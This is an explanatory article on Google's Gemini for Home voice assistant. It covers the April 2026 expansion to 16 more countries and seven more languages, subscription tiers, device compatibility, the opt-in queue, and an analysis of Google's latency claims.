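# Gemini for Home and its expansion to 16 more countries

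## Google's smart speakers and the move from Assistant to Gemini

On 7 April 2026, Google opened early access to the Gemini for Home voice assistant, its replacement for Google Assistant on smart speakers and displays, in 16 more countries and seven more languages. Until then, it was available only in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Two weeks later, Google released Continued Conversation, a setting that lets people follow up on a request without repeating "Hey Google". The release notes for Google's smart-home products list both changes (Google, 2026).

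A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection that carries out spoken requests. It treats speech as a request only after it detects a wake phrase, which is "Hey Google" or "OK Google" on Google's products. It can play music, set timers, answer questions and control connected devices, such as lamps, plugs, thermostats, locks, blinds, cameras and anything else in the house that software can switch or read over a network. A smart display adds a screen, which can show a recipe, a weather chart or the picture from a doorbell camera.

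People manage these through the Google Home app on a phone. They use it to add each device, name it and assign it to a room, and a request such as "turn on the kitchen lights" works only if someone has done that. The app also has on-screen controls for each device and stores automations, which are rules such as turning on the porch light at sunset. In October 2025 Google rebuilt the app around three tabs, which cover devices, the history of events in the home, and automations.

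### From matched commands to free wording

Broadly, Google Assistant matched each spoken request to a pattern that Google had prepared, such as "add [item] to my shopping list", then filled in the blank and ran the action. It tolerated some variation in phrasing, but the request had to fit one of these patterns. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini for Home*, said that for years people had needed "rigid, specific commands" to talk to their homes.

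A large language model is trained on large amounts of text. It interprets the whole sentence, then generates a reply, an instruction to other software, or both. The same contrast exists outside Google. *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), from the open-source project Home Assistant, says that the project's non-AI assistant works from a predetermined list of mostly home-control commands, while a language model connected to the same system can take open-ended questions.

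Assistant and Gemini handle shopping lists differently. Under Assistant, as Google described it, someone planning a meal looked up a recipe, worked out what was missing and then dictated items such as eggs, milk and noodles. With Gemini, the person can say "add ingredients for Pad Thai to my shopping list", and the model has to supply the ingredients from what it learned in training. Google promised that Gemini would also ask about portion sizes or dietary restrictions before writing the list.

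Gemini improves on Assistant for requests with some structure. *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) lists several kinds, including three commands in one sentence (dim the lights, play music, set a timer) and a correction halfway through, where the user first asks for the coffee maker to be turned off and then asks for it to be turned on. A pattern with one blank has no obvious way to handle such a correction.

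The move to Gemini risks making simple commands less reliable. A command matcher fails predictably, so people can learn which phrases work. A language model generates each response afresh, so it can misread a request that the older system had handled for years, or give a fluent but false account of what is happening in the house. Google has acknowledged such errors. In its notes for 27 May 2026, it reported fewer cases of Gemini wrongly claiming that it could not do something it supports, such as playing music or controlling lights. In November, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, described two more errors that Google had just fixed. Gemini sometimes lost track of the conversation when a user turned the living room lights off and then asked for them back on, and it sometimes insisted that nothing was playing when a user asked it to stop the music.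 Google published no failure rates with these fixes, so they don't show how common the errors were.

Amazon had similar problems when it rebuilt Alexa around a language model. According to a Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted, the new Alexa could respond to "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" by adjusting both the lights and the thermostat, but it sometimes struggled with basic commands. That is one reviewer's experience with a different product, but it makes it less likely that Google's trouble came only from a few careless bugs.

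### The October 2025 launch

Google launched Gemini for Home, a set of Gemini-based features for speakers, displays, cameras, doorbells and the Google Home app, on 1 October 2025. It promised to bring the features to every speaker, smart display, camera and doorbell it had made in the previous decade, so most owners would not need to buy anything.

Google promised that the voice assistant would have ten new voices, remember the conversation so far and handle exceptions ("turn off all the lights, except for the office lights"), which Google called "a huge user request". In its example of conversational memory, a user asks why a dishwasher won't drain, checks the filter and asks what to try next, and the assistant connects the two questions. The user says "Hey Google" both times. At launch the free assistant could remember the context but couldn't keep the microphone open for a follow-up question,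 a feature it gained in April 2026.

Google moved users to Gemini for Home in stages, starting with early access, in which households could sign up for an invitation to switch before general release. According to 9to5Google's *Google does Gemini for Home Q&A*, the voice assistant would start reaching speakers and displays in the United States on 28 October 2025, beginning with people who paid for Google's home subscription. Google then planned to reach all users with compatible devices in participating countries by early 2026.

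Google met its first target date, with Thurrott confirming that the US rollout began in late October. Thurrott also reported that Google later added Spanish and expanded from the United States and Canada to Mexico. Google missed its second target, if "all users" is read literally. Most of the countries had to wait until April, and Google was still calling the assistant an early access product when Keverenge wrote in late November 2026, thirteen months after the first American homes switched. By then, Google had also set 2 August 2027 as the date Google Assistant will stop working on home devices, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

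### The voice assistant and the app features

It is easy to misread the April announcement as the arrival of Gemini for Home in 16 countries. Most of those countries already had part of it. Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* divides the set into four components, and only one of them lives on the speaker:

- The Gemini for Home voice assistant answers on speakers and displays.
- Ask Home is a box in the Google Home app where people type or speak requests in ordinary language, to control devices, check on the house or set up automations.
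- Help me create, also in the app, turns a written description into an automation that the user can edit and save.
- The camera features write descriptions of recorded events, put more detail into alerts and produce Home Brief, a daily summary of what the cameras recorded.

Google released the app and camera features on a separate schedule from the voice assistant. It began rolling out the redesigned app worldwide on 1 October 2025, but the Gemini features inside it launched first in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 17 March 2026 Google extended them to 14 more countries, three weeks before a larger expansion of the voice assistant.

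Germany was among the 14 countries that got the app features in March, so households there could type questions to Ask Home in the spring. Their speakers stayed on Google Assistant because Germany was not among the 16 countries that got the voice assistant in April. The first German invitations to the voice assistant went out on 2 June, eleven weeks after the app features arrived.

### What is free and what costs money

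The basic voice assistant costs nothing beyond the price of the speaker. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* puts home controls, general questions, music, alarms, timers, calendars, notes, lists, reminders and Continued Conversation in the free tier. Other features need Google Home Premium, the subscription that replaced Nest Aware, Google's older plan for storing camera video. Premium has two levels, Standard and Advanced. Google automatically moved Nest Aware subscribers to Standard and Nest Aware Plus subscribers to Advanced. The table gives US prices.

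| | No subscription | Standard | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0 | $10 a month or $100 a year | $20 a month or $200 a year |
| Basic voice assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continued Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live (open-ended spoken conversation) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help me create | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask Home | Some functions | Adds help with automations | Adds camera search |
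| Video of camera events | Up to 6 hours, depending on the camera | 30 days | 60 days |
| Continuous camera recording | No | No | 10 days, on most wired models |
| Event descriptions, camera search, Home Brief | No | No | Yes |

The launch announcement made the difference between the $10 and $20 plans unclear. It listed Gemini Live, Home Brief and video search together as Premium features, then gave a starting price of $10 a month. The $10 plan includes Gemini Live, but Home Brief and video search, which took up much of the announcement, require the $20 plan.

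Some people already have a plan through another Google subscription. In October 2025, 9to5Google reported that Google AI Pro, a general AI subscription at $19.99 a month, included the Standard plan, and that its subscribers could pay $10 more for Advanced. Google AI Ultra, then $249.99 a month, included Advanced.

The prices of the two home plans had not changed at the start of December 2026, according to *Google Home Premium could soon add a new 'Lite' subscription* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026). Schenck and AssembleDebug also found the word "Lite" next to "Standard" and "Advanced" in the code of a new version of the Google Home app. They acknowledge that "Lite" might be a cheaper plan or might equally be a new label for people who pay nothing, and Google has announced neither.

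### Which speakers and displays work

Google came close to keeping its promise about old hardware, at least for products with its own name on them. The complete assistant, including Gemini Live for those who pay, runs on these devices:

- Speakers: Google Home Speaker (2026), Nest Audio, Nest Mini (second generation) and Google Home Mini (first generation).
- Displays: Nest Hub (first and second generation) and Nest Hub Max.

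The original Google Home, the Google Home Max and the Nest Wifi point, a Wi-Fi extender with a built-in speaker, get most features but not Gemini Live. Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, attributes this to inadequate hardware. Google has extended Live to more devices at least once. In July 2026, Morgan (2026), in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live*, reported that it was coming to first-generation speakers and displays. The first-generation devices with Live on Google's current list are the Home Mini and the Nest Hub, while the original Google Home is still excluded.

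Officially, all speakers that other companies built around Google Assistant get the core Gemini features, but not Gemini Live. Grush found confirmed upgrades for some Insignia and Lenovo owners, but his own Lenovo display and JBL Link View stayed on Google Assistant after he switched his household to Gemini. The JBL still controlled his lights and plugs but failed more often on searches and other general requests. He advises Sonos owners to wait, because Sonos's special commands can stop working entirely when the household moves to Gemini.

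This matters more than it would for an ordinary software update, because nobody can try the new assistant on one speaker. The switch applies to the whole home and to everyone in it. Compatible devices change together, devices that become compatible later change automatically, and Google offers no way back to Google Assistant. A household with four Nest speakers and one Sonos in the living room therefore has to decide for all five. (Anyone unsure which assistant a home is running can look at the voice names in the app. Google Assistant's voices are named after colours, such as Red, and Gemini's after plants, such as Pothos.)

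### The Google Home Speaker

Every household that joined Gemini for Home in April 2026 used equipment designed for Google Assistant. Google's first speaker built for Gemini was late. In October 2025, Google promised to release it in 19 countries in spring 2026, according to 9to5Google. Pre-orders opened on 17 June, and Chen and Alexander wrote that it would reach shops on 25 June at $99.99.

The Google Home Speaker is a small fabric-covered device with a ring of light at its base that shows when it is listening, processing or replying. Droid Life (2026) lists three microphones for picking up voices across a room, a switch that mutes them, 1 GB of memory and a processor with a section dedicated to AI calculations. The speaker also works as a border router for Thread, a low-power wireless network that some lamps, locks and sensors use, so it can connect those devices to the home network without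 a separate hub. Two speakers can pair with a Google TV Streamer, Google's television box, for surround sound.

Any home that adds the speaker also becomes eligible to opt in to Gemini for Home. Google included six months of the Standard plan, worth $60 at the monthly rate, for new subscribers who bought and activated the speaker by 30 September 2026. The $99.99 price is best read as a launch price, because on 31 August Google raised prices on nearly all its Nest cameras and doorbells (Schoon, 2026, *Google Nest lineup gets a price hike*) and added $50 to the TV Streamer.

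## The 16 countries, the languages and the queue to join

Google expanded Gemini for Home to 16 more countries on 7 April 2026: Japan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Spain, Italy, Switzerland, Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands. Some households there waited weeks to get the voice assistant, and others could not join because of the type of Google account one member used.

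### From one country to twenty

Google first launched Gemini for Home in the United States on 28 October 2025, in English only. Anish Kattukaran, Google's chief product officer for Home and Nest, said on X that Canada was next and promised French for the new year, the technology site Android Authority reported. French arrived on 17 March 2026, when Google "expanded Early Access to include all of Canada", so some Canadians, presumably English speakers, apparently already had the assistant. According to its notes for 31 March, Google then added Mexico and made Spanish available in every supported country.

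| Date | Country | New languages | Countries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | United States | English | 1 |
| 17 March 2026 | All of Canada | French | 2 |
| 31 March 2026 | Mexico | Spanish | 3 |
| 7 April 2026 | The 16 countries above | Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Japanese, Norwegian, Swedish | 19 |
| 2 June 2026 | Germany | None | 20 |

Google's count of 19 countries was correct on 27 May. The number had risen to 20 by 11 June, when Kattukaran told early access users that there were 20 countries and ten languages, according to jetstream.blog's *New Google Home Speaker Launching the Third Week of June 2026* (2026).

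Google had picked these countries six months before the April expansion. In October 2025, before the first American speakers switched, 9to5Google published the plan for early access sign-ups. Sign-ups would open first in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, then in 14 more countries from the following week. Those are the same 20 countries that had the voice assistant in June 2026. Japan is the only Asian country on the list, which leaves out India and all of Africa and South America.

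There is no sign that Google added a 21st country between September and early December 2026. Its help pages listed the same 20 in late August, and later Google Home updates in the news were about other things. *Google Home update rolling out with better 'Find My Phone' voice commands* (Schoon, 2026) covered the update of 30 September. A month later, *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) covered a set of repairs, and in mid-November *Gemini Live is Google Home's next upgrade project* (Diaz, 2026) described a planned upgrade to the paid conversation mode. Google could have added a country without the press noticing, but that would be out of character, since it greeted German users in their own language.

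### Germany and the app features

Google's notes for 17 March cover both the voice assistant's arrival in the rest of Canada and the separate expansion of the app and camera features to 14 countries. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home expansion accelerates as Google clears waitlists daily* (2026) appears to confuse the two, since it traces the European and Asian rollout of the voice assistant back to an announcement in March.

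By 7 April, Germany and all 16 new voice assistant countries already had the app features. For the next eight weeks, Germany was the only country with the app features but no voice assistant. A Google help page from that period listed 19 countries for the voice assistant and 20 for Ask Home.

In its 2 June notes, Google gave no reason for the delay. It described the launch in Germany as a continuation of its international expansion and said that invitations would start going out.

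The German language can't be the whole explanation, because Google had supported German since 7 April, when Austria and Switzerland joined. Google lists the German of Germany separately from the Austrian and Swiss versions, so that version may have needed more work, although it would be odd to finish the one with the most speakers last. Limited capacity is another possible explanation, since Google was still struggling in early May to admit everyone in the 16 countries, and Germany has more people than any European country among them. Both explanations are guesses. If Google kept to its October plan for sign-ups, some German households had by then been waiting for more than seven months.

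### Seven new languages, nine names

In the April release notes, Google announced seven new languages but listed nine: Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Norwegian and Swedish. People in the United States and Canada were already using English and French, so only the other seven were new. Together with the three languages Google supported before April (English, French and Spanish), they make ten. jetstream.blog's *Gemini for Home Latest Update* (2026) calculates the total the same way, and 9to5Google's *Google Home expands Gemini access globally as the Assistant replacement improves* (2026) lists all ten.

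It is hard to see how Google chose the nine languages. The list omits Spanish, even though Spain is one of the new countries, and includes English and French, which the assistant already spoke. Google does warn at the top of the page that it produces these notes "with the help of Gemini" and that they may need corrections.

Google has to support each of the ten languages country by country. After Germany joined, Google published a longer list with 24 entries, most of which pair a language with a country. English had seven versions, French four, and German and Spanish three each.

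The languages on that list don't always match the countries' official languages. Finland is the clearest case, because its entry is "English (Finland)" and Finnish does not appear. Swedish, Finland's other national language, appears only as "Swedish (Sweden)". A household in Helsinki could therefore join in April but could not talk to its speakers in Finnish. Belgium has entries for Dutch and French but not German, which is also an official language there. Switzerland has entries for French and German. Italian appears once with no country beside it, so it is unclear whether Italian-speaking Swiss homes can use it.

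Gemini's knowledge of Finnish is probably not the obstacle. On 17 March, three weeks before Finland joined, Google included Finnish among the 30 languages that paying subscribers could translate between by voice in Gemini Live. For household commands, the assistant also has to recognise the names people give their lamps and rooms, for example, and Google may have wanted more testing before it let people control their homes in Finnish.

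By late August Google had cut the list back to just the names of ten languages. The shorter list is less useful because someone in Finland can still see that Finnish is missing but can no longer see that Google offers English there instead. Google warns on the same page that a language may be available "but it may not be available in your country yet", so anyone who wants to join has to check both the language and the country.

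### How a household joins

Google's help page sets out a procedure that begins, rather unexpectedly, outside the Google Home app:

1. The person signing up opens Google Groups, Google's service for mailing lists and discussion groups, and makes sure that the global setting "Add me to their groups" has a tick beside it. Google doesn't explain why. Presumably it keeps its list of early access users as a group.
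2. In an up-to-date Google Home app, they tap their profile picture, then "Home settings", then "Early Access", and ask to join.
3. They wait for Google to send a notification with the title "Introducing Gemini for Home". A banner offering to set up the assistant also appears in the home's settings.
4. They tap "Get started", go through Google's disclosures, choose whether to filter answers on sensitive topics, and complete the switch.

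Joining the queue, which Google describes as a way "to express interest", doesn't commit a household to switching. A household can keep Google Assistant while it waits, or by ignoring the invitation when it comes. The set-up that follows "Get started" switches the whole home to Gemini, and this can't be undone. One person with a phone can make the switch for the whole family, so it makes sense to ask the others first.

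Gemini for Home also needs recent software. In April Google asked for version 4.12 or newer of the Home app, though the troubleshooting advice on its help page lists 4.1 or higher. The difference soon stopped mattering, because the app had reached version 4.18 by 8 June. Google's own speakers need version 3.76 or higher of their internal software, and its displays need version 28. Google also advises Android users to update Speech Recognition and Synthesis, a separate component on the phone, before they start.

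Google also runs two other preview programmes with similar names, so people can sign up for the wrong one. Public Preview lets people try new features in the Google Home app, and the Preview Program delivers early versions of the internal software for speakers, displays and streaming devices. Joining them does not put someone in the queue for Gemini.

Users can check whether the switch has worked by asking the speaker what it is. According to Google's help page, Gemini should answer that it is a "language learning model", presumably a mistake for "large language model".

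### A week that became seven

Google said in its April notes that early access would reach "all eligible users that choose to opt-in over the next week". Kattukaran gave the same period, and Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Early Access Expands to 16 New Countries* said everyone should see an invitation within a week.

Google's Australian team gave a different timetable. Its post *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026), dated 10 April, announced that the Australian rollout was starting that day, three days after the date in the release notes, and promised the assistant to all existing users "over the coming months". The two timetables could both be right if the week applied to people who had signed up and the months to everyone else who owned a Google speaker.

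Even on that reading, Google took longer than a week. On the first weekend of May, almost four weeks after the announcement, Kattukaran wrote that Google was "clearing" the queue "every day" and had made "significant" expansions in the previous two weeks, according to Schoon in *Google Home will roll out Gemini upgrades more widely in Europe, Asia-Pacific*. He added that opting in through the app "bumps you to the top of the list". That suggests the list also included people who hadn't signed up, and that Google was reaching them more slowly.

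Demand seems to be part of the reason for the wait. Android Authority reported that Google had increased its capacity because so many people wanted to join. This probably means adding capacity on the servers that run the language model, since each new home sends requests to them. Android Authority was not especially surprised by the pace, and said Google's other phased releases also tend to keep people waiting longer than they would like.

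On 27 May, fifty days after the April announcement, Google let all existing users in the 19 countries opt in, except homes with certain kinds of account. The 19 included the United States, so some American households may have waited nearly seven months after the first invitations in October.

It is less clear whether the queue disappeared that day. In late August, Google's help page still had instructions to request access and wait for a notification. Invitations may have been arriving quickly by then, or Google may not have updated the page. Germany joined six days after the general opening and, like the other countries, started with invitations. Google's notes for 2 June give no date by which every German household would receive one.

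The wait probably did little harm. Households in the queue still had Google Assistant, and those that joined in late May got a better product than those that joined in early April. One early user complained in a comment under 9to5Google's article about having to say "Hey Google" before every request. On 21 April Google released Continued Conversation, which lets users make follow-up requests without repeating the phrase, and in early May it moved Gemini for Home to a newer Gemini model. Since nobody can go back to Google Assistant after switching, missing the first few weeks may have been an advantage.

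### Homes that could not join

On 27 May Google excluded enterprise (Google Workspace) accounts and Family Link child accounts from the general opening. Google said a home could not opt in if "your Google Home has one of these accounts", so a child's account also shut out adults in the same home who had ordinary Gmail addresses.

Google Workspace is the version of Gmail, Calendar and related services that Google sells to organisations. Some families also use it to get email addresses at their own domain. On the day Google announced the 16 countries, it also updated the Home app so that those families could invite people from other domains to their home, bring over older Nest accounts and set up the newest Nest thermostat, doorbell and cameras. The voice assistant did not support Workspace accounts, and in late August Google was still telling people to use a personal account instead.

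Google's statements about children are harder to reconcile. In the notes for 31 March, Google told families that Gemini for Home was available to children with supervised accounts, which parents manage through its Family Link app. It repeated this on 7 April, describing the assistant as "ready for the whole family", and Thurrott reported the news. On 13 April Google introduced parental controls that covered supervised accounts. Six weeks later it wrote that Family Link child accounts "are not yet supported".

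Both statements could be true if Google had built support for children in homes that had already switched, while its early access sign-up still turned away homes that already had a child's account. The April promise would then have covered far fewer families than it seemed to, because most families with a supervised child would have set up the account before any invitation arrived. Google might instead have admitted such homes in April and stopped after finding a problem, but the word "yet" suggests that the support had never been there.

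Later help pages suggest that Google no longer excludes homes that have a child as a member. The troubleshooting list from late August includes Workspace accounts as an obstacle but does not mention children's accounts. Google's page about children and Google Assistant tells parents that once they have upgraded to the Gemini for Home voice assistant, "your child now has access to Gemini". Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* requires each child to be a member of the home for the controls to work properly, which would make little sense if a child's membership still excluded the home.

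None of these pages gives a date for the change, and the two about children are themselves undated, so they may describe homes that switched another way. A family with a supervised child can check whether its home has been offered Gemini by looking for the Gemini setup banner in the home's settings.

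## How a spoken command reaches a light, and what "40% faster" means

After a home switches from Google Assistant to Gemini, the command "Hey Google, turn on the lights" takes a different route, which was slower for at least some early users. In March 2026 Google said it had cut the wait for common commands by up to 40%. How much of that a person notices depends on how long each step takes between the last spoken word and the light turning on, and on how long the command took before. Google did not give the earlier time.

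### From "Hey Google" to the lamp

A spoken command to a lamp generally passes through seven stages:

1. A small program on the speaker detects the wake phrase.
2. The system decides that the person has finished talking, usually after a short silence. This is end-of-speech detection.
3. Speech recognition turns the sound into words.
4. The language model interprets the words and writes an instruction for other software.
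5. The system looks up which devices "the lights" refers to, using the names and rooms from the Google Home app.
6. The instruction travels to the lamp.
7. The speaker confirms the action with a sound or a short reply.

Google's release notes describe changes to several of these stages: how the assistant judges that someone has finished speaking, how it recognises device commands and processes the layout of a home, and how it words its replies. The order of the stages and the account of speech recognition are inferred from how voice assistants usually work. Gemini may combine some stages. Some newer models process sound directly, without transcribing it first, and a model given a list of the home's devices with the request can interpret the request and choose the lamp in one step.

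The instruction can reach the lamp in two ways. Many lamps receive commands from their maker's servers, so Google's servers send a message to the maker's, which send another back to the house. A lamp two metres from the speaker can then depend on two companies' data centres. With local control, a hub inside the home, often the smart speaker or display itself, passes the instruction to the lamp over the home network. Google's servers probably still interpret the sentence, but the maker's servers are not involved.

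### Adding up the wait

Latency is the time between the end of a spoken request and the response or action. The wake phrase comes before that point, so it doesn't count. For a lamp, the remaining stages add up:

latency = end-of-speech wait + speech recognition + interpretation + device lookup + delivery to the lamp

Each term covers only the time that a stage adds after the last word. Speech recognition adds little when it runs while the person is still talking, as it often does. The sum excludes the spoken confirmation because the lamp may already be on when the smart speaker starts to reply. For a timer or a weather question, the measured time ends when the reply begins.

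In an example with invented numbers, a command takes 3.0 seconds, and a 40% cut brings it down to 1.8 seconds. But 1.2 of the original 3.0 seconds depend on things Google doesn't control, such as the home's internet connection and the lamp maker's servers. If those 1.2 seconds stay the same, Google has to cut the rest of the time by two thirds, from 1.8 seconds to 0.6.

If Google measured only its own part, the user's total wait falls by less than 40%. Cutting Google's 1.8 seconds by 40% saves 0.72 seconds, so the whole command takes 2.28 seconds instead of 3.0, or 24% less time. Google did not specify whether it measured the whole command or only its own part.

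### Why a language model takes longer

Google Assistant had little to work out because it matched commands to patterns, whereas a language model has to compose a function call, a line of code that names the action and its details in the exact form the receiving software accepts. Georgia Tech professor Mark Riedl described this step in *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), Digitpatrox's repost of The Verge's article, to explain why the new assistants make mistakes, but he gave no timings. The extra work takes time because of how these models produce their output.

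A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it runs a large calculation for each one. Before writing the first token, it processes its input, which in a smart home probably includes Google's standing instructions, the recent conversation and some description of the devices. Some models also reason before they answer, generating tokens that the user doesn't hear. In an invented example, a model that produces 100 tokens a second takes 0.3 seconds to write a 30-token function call, and 200 tokens of reasoning beforehand add two seconds. The model may then have to run again to word the confirmation.

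Google appears to have traded speed for ability at least once. On 13 April it announced it was "adding more thinking capabilities" to notes and lists, so that Gemini could carry out requests such as removing all the vegetables from a shopping list. Eight weeks later it promised "less lag" in the same features, though it did not connect the two changes.

It is unclear whether reasoning also slowed down the lights. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026), written for professional installers, calls this explanation unconfirmed. It compares Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude, which can take a few seconds to handle a complex request.

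Simple commands don't need all these steps. An assistant can first check whether the words match a known command, such as "turn on the [room] lights", and pass the request to the language model only if nothing matches. Home Assistant, an open-source project, lets users set up their systems this way. A company can also send easy requests to a smaller model, skip the reasoning, or confirm with a fixed sound. The risk is that the assistant acts on a partial match. For example, it might turn the lights on immediately when someone says "Turn on the lights when I get home".

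### Where the 40% came from

The claim slightly predates the release notes that made it well known. In early March 2026, Anish Kattukaran, Google's product chief for the home, wrote on X that Google had finished a "major under-the-hood" update aimed at "hundreds" of the most common device commands. He had posted it by 7 March, the date of Creative Collaboration's *Google just made Gemini for Home much faster* (2026). "We've slashed latency by 30%-40% for these top requests", he wrote, as quoted in Schoon's *Google Home voice commands should be ‘snappier’ with fewer errors*. He added that error rates were dropping "significantly" but gave no number.

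In its notes for 17 March, Google said everyday commands such as "Turn on the lights" should see "latency improvements up to 40%". This is a weaker claim than a range of 30% to 40%, which suggests that most of the targeted commands improved by at least 30%. "Up to 40%" would also cover a command that became only 5% quicker.

Google probably described the same update twice, because both descriptions give the same commands and the same maximum of 40%. Two separate 40% cuts would have shortened the original wait by 64%, and Google would presumably have advertised that figure instead.

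Some press coverage dropped the words "up to". Android Authority's *Google Home is finally cleaning up its act* (2026) kept them, but 9to5Google's *The Gemini for Home voice assistant is now more concise* and Gizmodo's headline, *Using Gemini to Turn on Your Lights Is Now 40% Faster*, gave a flat 40%.

Neither Kattukaran's post nor the March notes gives a baseline, an average or a test method. The missing baseline matters most because response times varied widely between users. In Android Central's *Hop to it*, one user on X recalled waiting 10 to 15 seconds for Gemini to turn off the lights. A 40% cut would leave that person waiting 6 to 9 seconds. Gizmodo's reviewer was used to a pause of about four seconds, which would fall to 2.4. Google's figure could be accurate in both homes even if voice control remained too slow to be convenient in the first.

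An average would show how the speed of a typical command changed. A description of the test method would show whether Google timed commands in real homes or in a laboratory, and whether it measured until its servers finished or until the light came on.

The 40% figure is also of little use to households in the 16 countries that joined on 7 April. Google did not repeat it in that day's release notes, and it makes a comparison with the version of Gemini from before the March update, which those households never used. A family in Lyon or Osaka would need a comparison with the Google Assistant they were giving up.

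### Shorter replies

On 17 March, Google also shortened Gemini's spoken confirmations for alarms, timers, notes, lists and calendar events. The assistant now replies "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM".

The new sentence has five words where the old one had eight. At an ordinary speaking pace of about two and a half words a second, that saves a little over a second of listening. The alarm itself isn't set any sooner, but the exchange ends earlier, and someone who sets several alarms and timers a day may well notice this more than a small cut in latency. (A shorter sentence also takes a language model less time to write, although the speaker can usually start talking before the model has finished.)

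### Up to 1.5 seconds off lights and plugs

On 28 April, Google made its only speed claim in seconds. It said lights and plugs now responded up to 1.5 seconds sooner because it had changed how it processed device commands and home layouts. It also promised "near-instant execution" for basic timer commands. The improvements were at first available only in English, French and Spanish, so households using the seven languages added three weeks earlier had to wait. Google said there were "more languages coming soon" but gave no date.

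The improvement is limited to three languages, so it probably didn't come from faster servers, which would have helped everyone at once. A new way of recognising the wording of commands would need work, or at least testing, in each language. The limit could therefore reflect a shortcut for common phrases of the kind described above, or a cautious release of a new model.

CE Pro reasoned that if Google could save 1.5 seconds, the delays must have been at least that long. That must be true of the commands that sped up the most, but it doesn't show how long the usual delay was, because "up to" again gives only the maximum saving.

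The 40% and 1.5-second savings come from different updates six weeks apart, so they can't be combined to work out the old wait. Doing so would give 3.75 seconds, which is right only if both figures describe the same saving on the same command. The largest percentage saving and the largest saving in seconds may also come from different homes. Changes to how Google processes home layouts might help most in a house with 80 devices and hardly at all in a flat with one lamp.

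Applying the 40% cut and then the 1.5-second cut doesn't give a reliable combined figure either. A command that took 5.0 seconds would fall to 3.0 and then to 1.5, a total reduction of 70%. A command that took 2.0 seconds would fall to 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 seconds still to be removed. Calculating a combined figure requires timings of the same commands before March and after April, which Google has not published with either claim.

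### Speed work from May to November

Google kept announcing faster commands for the rest of the year, but neither its May and June notes nor the press coverage of its later updates gave further figures. On 11 May it said its servers were processing device commands more efficiently. Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026) also noted quicker alarms and timers in that update. On 27 May Google announced faster commands for stopping and snoozing alarms. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, a June update further reduced latency and accidental activations by sounds that resemble the wake phrase.

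For the lamp makers' side of the chain, Google launched Home Vitals in April. Google (2026), in its May developer newsletter, describes it as a set of tools that let makers monitor the connection between their products and Google Home, and find and fix errors. In its April release notes, Google blamed hidden connection errors for many slow responses and "offline" messages. Makers can now see if their servers often drop Google's messages, but Home Vitals is a page for developers, so the owner of a slow lamp still has to guess which company is responsible.

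Home Vitals also depends on makers acting on what they find. In October Google reduced its reliance on makers' servers. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that people with a Philips Hue bridge, the box that connects Hue lamps to a home network, could now have a Google hub control the lamps locally. The connection uses Matter, an industry standard that lets devices from different makers work together. Google said that other Matter devices with a compatible hub should respond faster too, and compared the result to "flipping a physical switch".

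Local control can reduce delays that faster Google servers can't. In the invented example, the command took 1.8 seconds after the 40% cut, and 1.2 of those seconds were outside Google's control. If a local connection reduced the 1.2 seconds to 0.3, the light would come on after 0.9 seconds, half the previous wait. Local control would not speed up Wi-Fi lamps that work only through their maker's servers.

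The next update, on 29 October, mostly fixed bugs. Schenck (2026), in *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs*, lists no new claim about voice speed. Two weeks later Google updated timers and alarms again, this time speeding up the commands that set, check and cancel them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, adds that broadcasts (announcements played on other speakers in the house) should also start sooner.

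On 25 November Keverenge reported that Google had finished rolling out to all early access users speed improvements for common smart-home commands, such as those for lights and thermostats. Google had said something similar in March, when Kattukaran wrote that the 30% to 40% improvement had finished rolling out. The November improvements came with no figures, so their size can't be compared with March's.

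### What reviewers timed

The independent timings are informal. Gizmodo's reviewer tried about six light commands on an old Nest Mini after the 17 March update. The other three reviews covered the Google Home Speaker, which Google released in June. BGR's *Google Home Speaker Review* compared it with two Amazon Echo devices running Alexa+, Amazon's assistant built on a language model. Fast Feed's *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn’t ready for it* reposts a review for The Verge by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who also compared the speaker with Alexa+ over five days. Android Central's *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI* covers about a week of use in a home that already had older Google speakers.

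| Review | Request | Gemini for Home | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | Lights on or off | Mostly quick, once 4 seconds | Not tested |
| Gizmodo | Weather | 2 to 3 seconds | Not tested |
| BGR | Light on | 5 to 10 seconds | About 0.5 seconds |
| Fast Feed | Three actions in one sentence | 10 seconds | Under 3 seconds |
| Fast Feed | "Turn on the lights" | Sometimes close to 10 seconds | No figure |
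| Android Central | Lights, cameras or weather | About 1 second | Not tested |
| Android Central | Set a timer | Often 20 to 25 seconds | Not tested |
| Android Central | Add bananas to a list | 5 to 10 seconds | Not tested |

Only Gizmodo's reviewer says how many attempts they made, and none of the four reviewers explains how they measured the time. BGR's times of half a second against five to ten seconds would make Alexa+ ten to twenty times faster, but its review concludes that Amazon's speakers are "five times faster". Even so, two reviewers separately found Alexa+ faster by margins too large to be explained by hand-timing errors.

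Gemini itself may not have been the slow part. BGR's reviewer wrote that he couldn't tell where the breakdown was. Even if both assistants controlled the same lamp, Amazon might have reached it over the local network while Google went through the lamp maker's servers.

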